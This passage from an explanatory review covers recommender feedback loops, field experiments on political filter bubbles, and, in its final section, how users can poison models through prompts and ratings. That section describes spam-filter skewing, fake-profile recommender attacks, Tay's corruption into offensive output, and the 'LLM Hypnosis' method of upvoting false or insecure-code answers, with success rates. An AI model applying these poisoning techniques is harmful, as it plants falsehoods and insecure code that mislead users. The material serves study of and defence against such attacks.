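In simulations, the correction brought the urn model's patrols close to the estimated crime rates. It also worked with PredPol, a commercial program that assumes a crime can trigger others nearby, as an earthquake triggers aftershocks, although the program's predictions remained noisy. Both tests assumed that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption and say that the correction might fail if it is false.

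### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

When a system has many users, a feedback loop can also make their choices more alike. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of one person who likes drama and horror films and another who likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to recommend dramas first, both people rate them highly. The system then recommends more dramas and treats the two people as having the same taste, because neither has rated horror or science fiction films.

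*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) tested this in a simulation of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user chose one item based on its rank and a good but imperfect idea of how much they would like it. To measure how alike two users' choices were, the researchers divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. They compared the result with that of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

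When the recommenders trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar, but the effect soon faded. When they retrained at every step, the excess similarity kept growing, and users didn't like what they chose correspondingly more. This happened with all four standard types of recommender in the simulation, but not with random recommendations.

Users who lost the most value relative to the ideal recommender had generally become the most similar to their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because a model that describes everyone with a few numbers can miss rare preferences.

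A comparison with an ideal recommender cannot fully separate the effect of the loop from the effect of a simplified model. Krauth and colleagues therefore compared a model that learned from ratings of its own recommendations with an identical model that learned from ratings of randomly chosen items. The loop made users' recommendations more alike in a simulation based on real film ratings, but less alike in one based on Chaney and colleagues' design. Krauth and colleagues conclude that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than the loop.

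In these simulations, recommendations change what people choose but not what they like. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) allow tastes to change in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. Let μₜ(a) be a user's interest in item a at time t, and let ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ be the distance between the user's interests across all items at time t and their initial interests. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any given bound, even if it later falls back. They are strongly degenerate if it eventually exceeds any given bound and stays above it.

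For an item that the system never stops showing, weak degeneracy requires little more than some chance that a high interest rises further and a low one falls further. Even an interest that fluctuates around a stable average can be weakly degenerate, since rare swings of any size will happen given unlimited time. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people usually mean by a filter bubble. It also requires that each change is limited in size and that extreme interests become more extreme on average. Jiang and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, but do not test whether real people's interests meet them.

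They then simulated one user and 100 items, of which the system showed five at a time. Whether the user clicked on an item determined whether interest in it rose or fell. Every recommender except a random one soon narrowed to the same few items, and three features of the design affected the speed:

- **Accuracy:** Perfect knowledge of the user's current interests led to faster drift than learning from clicks. The fastest drift came from a recommender that knew which interests would change most quickly.
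- **Exploration:** Random recommendations led to the slowest drift. But adding a little noise to the perfectly informed recommender made the drift faster, because it came across items that could become more absorbing than its current favourites. Only larger amounts of noise slowed it down.
- **New items:** In a fixed pool, the system has to show at least one item endlessly. When the pool grew in proportion to time, the drift stopped for the random recommender and for two that learned from clicks while exploring. It continued for the perfectly informed ones.

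Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, seem to find the opposite, at least for individuals. They started with the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulated two more years of shopping, with monthly retraining. In each run, a fixed share of purchases (the adoption rate) came from a recommender's list of 20 items, and the rest came from a model of unaided choice.

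The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly across items and close to 1 if a few items account for most of them. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 100%, the average person's purchases became more even, and their coefficient fell by 11 to 35%, depending on the recommender. But with most recommenders, total purchases became more concentrated, and collective diversity fell by up to 28%.

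Individual diversity can rise while overall diversity falls. Suppose four shoppers each buy only their own favourite product, so the shop sells four products. If a recommender leads all four to buy vitamins and batteries instead, each person now buys two products rather than one, but the shop sells two rather than four. The Gini coefficient also doesn't count how many different products a person buys. At full adoption, a recommender called LightGCN offered only the 20 most popular items, and buying those 20 evenly counts as high individual diversity.

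At full adoption, similarity between shoppers rose by up to 110% with LightGCN but fell by up to 33% with NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the study. Users in Chaney and colleagues' study could likewise have become more alike while each chose a wider range of items.

The remaining conflict, over what happens to individuals, comes from two different comparisons. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shopping and music listening, and compared results both over time and between adoption rates, meaning how often people follow recommendations. At the end of the simulation, people who followed more recommendations could have more diverse purchases than people who followed fewer. But at any fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell over time, with every recommender and in both datasets. The rise reported in 2025 came from comparing runs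 with different adoption rates, whereas Jiang and colleagues followed one user over time.

The recommender may not be the only cause of this decline. Barlacchi and colleagues found that the adoption rate mainly affected the level of diversity, not its long-term direction. In their model, shoppers choosing without recommendations draw 40% of their options from their own most frequent past purchases and another 40% from current bestsellers, so simulated habits could reinforce themselves even without a recommender.

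### Language models and their users' beliefs

A similar loop could affect opinions if people adopt views from a chatbot and its developer then trains the next version on what they write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this could make a population confident in a false belief and hard to correct.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one language model estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making independent measurements, tells the model their current belief, and receives the model's combined estimate in return. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The model then learns from their inflated confidence. Let λ₁ be the weight that the model gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the model's.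 If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the double counting grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group settles on a wrong answer. Below 1, it finds the right one.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But they note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the language model does the same and gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. This is a much stronger requirement, because people would have to trust the model more than themselves.

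Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people who held opinions on a contested topic and consulted an authority. The same model played the authority, which had read all of their opinions. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one end of the range of views. The researchers had instructed the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how much real users defer to chatbots.

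The evidence from real users comes from the WildChat logs, which cover 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year. The researchers arranged the concepts in these conversations in a tree and measured the distance between randomly chosen pairs, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. A second test measured whether the trend turned suddenly downward when the site switched to a new version of a model. It did at all three switches with enough data, though the third result was not consistent across other measures of diversity. An analysis of the most active 1% of users, controlling for who they were and how they used the site, also gave a downward result, but it was statistically significant on only two of six measures.

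Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. For example, users could make different requests of a new version because it has different abilities, without any change in their beliefs. They also could not establish that OpenAI trained the new versions on these users' conversations, and less varied messages are only an indirect sign of less varied opinions.

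Personalisation might preserve more variety between people. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated writers and language models that adapt to each other, and found that the writers' language stayed more diverse when each model learned more from its own user. But Qiu and colleagues' condition can hold with just one person and one model, so personalisation may replace one shared feedback loop with many private ones.

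### What it costs to break the loop

Fully random recommendations would break the loop, but few people would want to use the product. Most developers who explore therefore do so with only a small share of their recommendations. Even this can reduce engagement in the short term, and ordinary A/B tests tend not to show the benefits. If one group of users helps the system discover a good new video, the system can recommend it to the other group too, so the difference between the groups disappears.

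Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this problem in an experiment on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. They divided both the users and the videos into groups, and each group of users could see only its own group of videos. One group's recommender reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for those slots and had to compete normally for the others.

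The researchers then counted how many videos succeeded without help. With exploration, 58.5% more videos received over 1,000 further positive reactions within a week. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of several thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million reactions. The gap widened over time, partly because creators in the exploration group made more videos that found an audience. Su and colleagues argue that users benefit from the larger selection in the long run, despite the initial loss of engagement.

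Showing users exploratory videos need not do much harm at first. *PIE* (2023) describes an A/B test on another video recommender in which one group saw exploratory videos, but the system did not learn from the group's reactions. The test therefore measured only the effect of replacing the usual recommendations. Strong connections between users and creators, the test's measure of success, still rose by 0.55%.

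Adding new items has a different limitation. Jiang and colleagues' "items" can be whole categories as well as single videos, and platforms get new categories much less often than new videos. A steady supply of new videos on the same subject would not stop a person's interest in that subject from becoming extreme. To prevent this, a system might have to stop recommending a subject the person enjoys.

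Causal adjustment corrects the training data and leaves the recommendations unchanged. Krauth and colleagues' method, CAFL, estimates how people would have rated items if the system's earlier predictions had not influenced which ones they saw. It uses inverse propensity weighting, based on the probability that the model in use at the time would recommend the item to the user.

Many systems never recommend the same item to a person twice, so the probability of recommending it falls to zero after the first time. CAFL handles this by reusing the earlier rating, assuming the person would respond the same way later. In the simplest case, its weights are those Farquhar and colleagues derived for active learning.

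In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. It also reduced homogenisation in the simulation where the loop had caused it, but increased homogenisation where the loop had not, as did training on random ratings. Developers therefore can't rely on removing the loop's effect to make recommendations more varied.

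CAFL does not remove the need for exploration either, because weighting can't make up for items the system had no chance of recommending to a user. It also aims to improve predictions, which may not help if recommendations change people's tastes. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user caused the fastest drift.

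## What field experiments show about filter bubbles

Simulations show how a recommender could narrow what people see, but only data on real people can show whether this happens and whether it matters. The phrase "filter bubble" combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| People see a narrow range of content, or an increasingly narrow one | Records of what people saw, with something to compare them to |
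| The algorithm causes the narrowness, rather than users' own choices | A comparison that changes the algorithm and holds users' choices fixed |
| The narrowness changes beliefs | An experiment that randomly gives people narrower or broader feeds and surveys them afterwards |

A narrow feed doesn't show that an algorithm narrowed it or that it changed the user's views. Someone who follows only left-wing accounts would have a narrow feed even without an algorithm, and may have chosen those accounts because of views they already held.

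The best-supported claim about filter bubbles is a mild one, that most people's feeds show them more from their own political side than from the other. Evidence is mixed on whether algorithms are the main cause. In experiments, making feeds more or less like-minded had little effect on beliefs, although there is good evidence that feeds can influence political views in other ways.

### How one-sided feeds are

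The most complete data come from the 2020 US election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of studies. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, Meta paid the research costs but had no right to block the results.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured what active adult US users saw on Facebook from June to September 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. About 21% of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and 23% got less than a quarter from them. Political content made up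 only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

These figures show that feeds were one-sided in the summer of 2020, but not that they were becoming more so. There is less evidence that feeds narrow over time. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) reviews earlier work, including a long-term study in which a film recommender's suggestions became slightly narrower, and a study of Google News that found no strong evidence of a filter bubble.

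### Separating the algorithm from the user

Comparing two feeds for the same person can isolate the algorithm's effect. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the newest posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues had several hundred US users run a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in each feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

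For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 52.4% and 54.2%. By this measure, the feed Democrats had put together themselves was more one-sided than the algorithmic one. Epstein and colleagues suggest that X's algorithm learned to show people posts that provoke arguments, which may explain the difference. But the algorithm also promoted political activists, especially those on the user's own side, so it did not make every part of the feed more mixed.

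Other researchers replace the user with an automated account, or "sock puppet". They give the account a viewing history, for example of right-wing videos, and program it to click on recommendations by a fixed rule. The account has no preferences, so any drift towards more extreme videos must come from how the recommender responds to the account's history and clicks.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such audits of YouTube. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content, although the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed more recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their accounts the histories of real users. When an account with an extremist history switched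 to moderate videos, the recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history.

Brown and colleagues had real users log in to their own accounts, start from an assigned video and follow a fixed rule for which recommendation to click, such as always the second, for more than 20 steps. This meant that participants did not choose what to watch during the study. Conservatives got somewhat more conservative recommendations than liberals did, but the correlation was modest, and recommendations leaned to the centre-right for everyone.

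Other audits also disagree. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two of them. One found a filter bubble, particularly for right-leaning users. The other covered 800 political channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and politically neutral content. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure a video's politics. One method infers it from the Twitter accounts that share the video. Liu and colleagues warn that this method may be unreliable when there is little data. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, so audits from different years may describe different systems.

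Automated accounts show how a recommender responds to certain behavior, but not how many people behave that way. Web-browsing records help measure that. In another study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people often reached YouTube videos through links on other sites, and that their interest in radical videos matched what they read elsewhere. *Examining media coverage of misinformation*, by the Media Bias Detector project, cites a study in which only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. This evidence suggests that user demand explains most extreme viewing, although recommendations may still introduce some people to it.

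### Making feeds more or less like-minded

Nyhan and colleagues tested how posts from like-minded sources affect beliefs in an experiment on 23,377 consenting Facebook users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook showed a randomly chosen group fewer posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from the other political side increased only modestly, because most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning.

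None of the eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. They included ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation (the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one). The experiment was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

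Reducing like-minded content on Facebook for three months did little to reverse any existing polarisation. For ethical reasons, the researchers chose not to test more one-sided feeds, so the experiment doesn't show what effect those would have.

Liu and colleagues made recommendations more one-sided on a website they built to resemble YouTube. In three of their four experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. In the slanted version, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. The researchers recruited 8,883 people across the four experiments, and the average viewing session lasted 23 minutes.

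The slant changed what people watched. With slanted recommendations, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. But their opinions hardly changed. Only two shifts in opinion were statistically significant, both in the same experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives shifted by 0.03, and moderates who started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05.

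The survey was sensitive enough to detect persuasion, because among moderates given slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea, that recommendations become more extreme as people keep watching. Participants saw a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and the increase in extremity made no detectable difference to their opinions.

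Liu and colleagues measured opinions on only two topics, immediately after one session, and their recommendations did not use each person's viewing history. They stress that they cannot rule out effects from years of exposure or on a small, susceptible group. But they also describe a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes.

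### Switching the algorithm on and off

Another experiment in the Meta project replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers had predicted that this would reduce polarisation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported that these users saw substantially different content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not change detectably.

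However, the control group's feed may not have been typical. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study, the control group therefore saw a feed that Facebook had adjusted to show less misinformation. This is a serious problem for conclusions about misinformation in people's feeds, but how much it affected the results on attitudes is less clear.

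Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed and about 3,800 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, each relative to people who kept their original feed.

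| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

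Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarisation. Switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome, even though about three times as many people took part in that comparison.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed users 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. Among participants who supplied feed data and had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up with chronological feeds that contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Long-term users of the algorithm had presumably followed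 such accounts already, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed.

People's opinions fit this explanation. After seven weeks, 40.9% of people who had switched to the algorithm had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 41.0% of existing users who stayed on the algorithm and 33.4% of people who stayed on the chronological feed.

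But the two groups of users may also differ in other ways. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were on average older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could also explain the asymmetry. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on and later off for the same people.

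The experiment is good evidence that a feed algorithm can change political opinions, but weak evidence that narrow feeds do so. The algorithm made the political mix in Democrats' feeds less one-sided, and their views barely changed. Republicans and independents appear to account for most of the conservative shift, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. The finding about followed accounts also complicates comparisons with chronological feeds. If the algorithm influenced whom people follow, a chronological feed partly reflects its earlier recommendations, so the comparison underestimates the algorithm's influence.

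### Changing how hostile a feed is

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the tone of people's feeds on X with a browser extension that reordered the algorithmic feed as people opened it. Their paper on the experiment, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, was published in *Science* in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

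The study lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91%. In a second experiment, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with control groups, ratings rose by 2.1 points among people shown fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 among those shown more.

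Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of reducing hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers measured the effect only one day after the experiment. Participants reported more anger and sadness while using the feed with extra hostile posts, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions in the final survey.

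The study took place during an election campaign and included only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. Changing the feed had no statistically significant effect on engagement, which suggests to Piccardi and colleagues that platforms could reduce hostility without losing much engagement. But the reposting rate was 0.46% among participants shown fewer hostile posts and 0.74% in the control group. The study was too small to rule out a real drop of that size, which would matter to a platform.

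### Why the results differ

The studies' results conflict less than they appear to. Switching off the algorithm on Facebook, Instagram or X had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on partisanship or affective polarisation. The effects they did find, of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, are about as small as the smallest effects that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so an effect of similar size could have gone undetected on Facebook.

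Differences between platforms probably matter too. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues captured on X were political, compared with 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, so changing the ranking on X affects much more political content. The direction of the effect could also depend on the platform owner's preferences and on which political posts attract the most engagement at the time.

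Another explanation is that hostility matters more than one-sidedness. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that changing people's exposure to different ideologies often does little, but changing their exposure to animosity has a measurable effect. This fits most of the results, but Nyhan and colleagues' experiment also reduced people's exposure to uncivil language and had no effect on their feelings towards the other party. Perhaps the reduction was too small, or incivility in general matters less than political hostility.

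The length of the experiments alone does not explain the pattern. The Meta experiments lasted three months and found no effect on attitudes, while Piccardi and colleagues found one after a week. But none of these studies can measure the effects of using a platform for years. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the Meta project, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the project's results apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020 and could differ over a longer period.

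Sceptics can point to longer-term data. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, used two large surveys that followed the same Americans over time, one about the 2020 election and one about the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. However, these findings are correlational and concern social media use in general rather than one-sided feeds.

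Small effects can still matter when a platform has many users. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra notes that about 21% of US adults say they use X, and that journalists and politicians carry its debates into other media.

Algorithms may also change what people post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which messages spread, which gradually changes the content available to everyone. Munger goes further in the newsletter *Never Met a Science* and suggests that the audience's influence on people who post is by far the largest effect of social media.

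The experiments on feeds could not detect whether algorithms change what people post. If a politician learned that angry posts reach more people and started writing more of them, users with algorithmic and chronological feeds would both see angrier posts, so comparing the two groups would miss the change. Su and colleagues divided up the videos as well as the users, but none of the political experiments did the same with posts. Clementson's article gives a reason not to treat the null results as proof that algorithms are harmless, but it is a commentary and does not establish how much harm they do.

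## How users poison a model through prompts and ratings

Most misleading feedback comes from people who mean no harm but are careless, polite or unlike most users. Data poisoning is deliberate, and anyone with an ordinary account can attempt it.

### What an ordinary account controls

A training record contains an input x, an output y and feedback f. How much of it an attacker controls depends on the product:

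| Source of training data | Who writes the input | Who produces the output | Who gives the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk reports | The sender of the email | The filter | The user |
| Thumbs-up clicks in a chatbot | The user | The model | The user |
| Corrected code suggestions | The user | The model, then the user | The user |
| Chatbot prompts alone | The user | The model | The developer's reward model |

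A spammer can act as both sender and user. In the last case, the developer collects only the users' prompts, has the model answer them, and uses a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good each answer is.

Attackers can also raise their propensity p by reacting to every reply. Developers who used Google's internal coding assistant rated about one reply in 180, so an attacker who rates every reply supplies about as many ratings as 180 developers who each send the same number of messages. Users of Meta's chatbot give hearts more rarely, so the factor there is about 1,000. Opening more accounts multiplies the effect again, unless the model's developer limits what each account can contribute.

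The attacker's goal affects how easily the developer will notice the attack. General damage, such as a spam filter that blocks legitimate mail, shows up in ordinary tests and complaints. A false claim learned by the model shows up only when someone asks about its subject. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain word or phrase, called the trigger, so the model can pass every test that lacks the trigger. Promotion of a product, video or software library can look like ordinary popularity.

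### Spam filters and recommenders

Spam filters were early targets because spammers gain directly from weakening them. The security researcher Elie Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, distinguishes data poisoning from adversarial inputs, which are messages crafted to fool a trained classifier. The most common form of poisoning Bursztein observes is "model skewing", in which the attacker tries to move the boundary between what the classifier accepts and rejects.

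Spammers can skew a spam filter with the same feedback buttons everyone else uses. They open many accounts, send their own spam to them and mark it as legitimate. If 300 real users report a message as junk and 700 fake accounts mark it as legitimate, a filter that gives every report equal weight will probably let similar messages through to everyone.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker could make a spam filter called SpamBayes useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. They also developed a targeted attack that stopped a victim from receiving specific emails. A company could use such an attack to keep a rival's offer from reaching a customer.

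According to F-Secure's *Adversarial attacks against AI*, attackers have also targeted the algorithms behind social networks' recommendations for many years. A standard method is to create fake profiles. Many recommenders predict what a person will like from the ratings of similar people. The attacker therefore uses each fake profile to give typical ratings to popular items, so that it resembles many real users. The attacker also gives the highest rating to the item they want to promote, and the recommender then suggests it to the real users.

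*The Like Trap* (2026) describes an attack that works through the victims' own likes. The attacker plants 200 posts in five stages on a simulated network whose users are AI agents. In each round, a recommender shows an agent ten posts, chosen for their similarity to what the agent has liked. During the first 100 rounds, the agents liked many posts from the first two stages. Posts from the third and fourth stages then began to appear, and those from the fifth appeared mainly after round 100. With most of the language models tested, agents liked the planted posts more often than the clean ones. The attack uses the same feedback loop that can create a filter bubble, but the attacker chooses which posts it leads to. People may not respond to the posts as these agents did.

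### What Tay learned and what it repeated

The most famous case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft designed it to imitate a 19-year-old American and to learn from conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

Many of the offensive tweets were phrases that users had told Tay to repeat. Repeating a phrase requires no training on users' messages, although it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built in this ability or Tay learned it.

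Tay also gave offensive replies without such a request. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered, "It was made up". According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay went from parroting users to generating offensive messages of its own within hours. This is consistent with learning from users, but the replies could also have come from its original training text or from earlier messages in the same conversation.

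Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability in Tay but did not say what the vulnerability was, The Next Web (2016) reported. A spokesperson told eWeek only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Tay is therefore good evidence that people will organise to corrupt a public chatbot, but weak evidence of how quickly their messages can change the underlying model.

### Rewarding an answer the model gives by chance

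Chatbot users can teach a model new falsehoods through ratings, even though they can't write its replies and can reward only what it says. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The attacker gives the model a true statement and a false one and asks it to pick one at random. If it picks the false one, the attacker clicks thumbs-up, and the log then contains a false statement that the model produced and a user approved. If it picks the true one, the attacker clicks thumbs-down.

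Models often go along with such requests. In Hillel and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. At a rate of 47%, an attacker needs about 430 prompts to collect 200 false statements to upvote, few enough for one person to send.

If users told the model to repeat the false statement, as Tay's users did, it would do so every time but learn very little. An output that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely, so the term ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes the output more likely, is close to zero.

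Let q be the probability that the model picks the false statement, and let s = log(q / (1 − q)) be its log-odds. The derivative of log q with respect to s is 1 − q, so each upvote raises s by an amount proportional to 1 − q. But the attacker can upvote the false statement only when it appears, which happens in a fraction q of attempts. The average increase in s per attempt is therefore proportional to q(1 − q), which is greatest when q is one-half.

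| Chance of the false statement | Upvotes per 100 attempts | Push per upvote | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the model is equally likely to produce the true and the false statement, each attempt gives the attacker about 25 times as much influence as at either extreme. Also downvoting the true statement doubles that influence in every row. Preference-tuning methods such as KTO and DPO add their own weighting factors, but their gradients contain the same term.

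Hillel and colleagues also attribute the attack's strength to choosing prompts where the tuned model and its frozen original copy assign similar probabilities to the output. But the two models are identical before tuning begins, so their probabilities match on every prompt, and this similarity can't distinguish the chosen prompts from others.

The attack prompts also have to resemble the question whose answer the attacker wants to change, or what the model learns from them may not affect that answer. In one version of the attack, the attacker adds the question to the end of the prompt.

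In their main experiments, Hillel and colleagues tuned Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from UltraFeedback. They then tested the model without the instruction to choose at random. One set of poisoned examples claimed that a fictional animal called a "wag" lives in the African jungle. On questions with two options, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterward, or 65% if the attack prompts had included the target question. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a developer who looked only at such tests would have missed the change.

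On a two-option question, 51% is about what guessing would give, so the basic attack brought the model close to chance on something it had usually got right. Adding the target question made it choose the false answer more often than the true one.

Two other attacks had more practical targets. One promoted false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The model chose the false option 81% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The rate was still 73% when the researchers mixed only 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones. The other attack rewarded code that skips the check of a website's security certificate, which could let someone intercept the connection. The poisoned model preferred the insecure version in 53% of two-option questions and wrote it in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests.

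### Where the attack fails

Teaching the model to state a false fact in its own words was much harder. The table shows results with 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. In the last row, the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, which ordinary users cannot do.

| Attack | False or insecure option chosen | False or insecure open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional animal, KTO | 51–65% | no visible effect |
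| Financial news, KTO | 81% | no visible effect |
| Insecure code, KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Fictional animal, DPO | 11% | 5% |
| Direct access to the training data | 97% | 93% |

The open-ended attacks on facts also failed with 5,000 examples and with up to 40% of the data poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues expect that enough poisoned feedback would overcome what the model learned earlier, but a single user could hardly supply half of a popular chatbot's feedback.

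These results suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do, such as writing insecure code, than to change an existing belief. How the attack obtains its answers may also matter. The prompt already contains the false sentence. Once the model starts copying that sentence, the remaining words are nearly certain, so an upvote barely changes their probability. The training then mostly strengthens the choice between two supplied statements, which is also what a two-option question tests. When the false answers were instead put directly into the training data, the model had to learn the whole sentence, and it later repeated the claim in 93% of open-ended answers.

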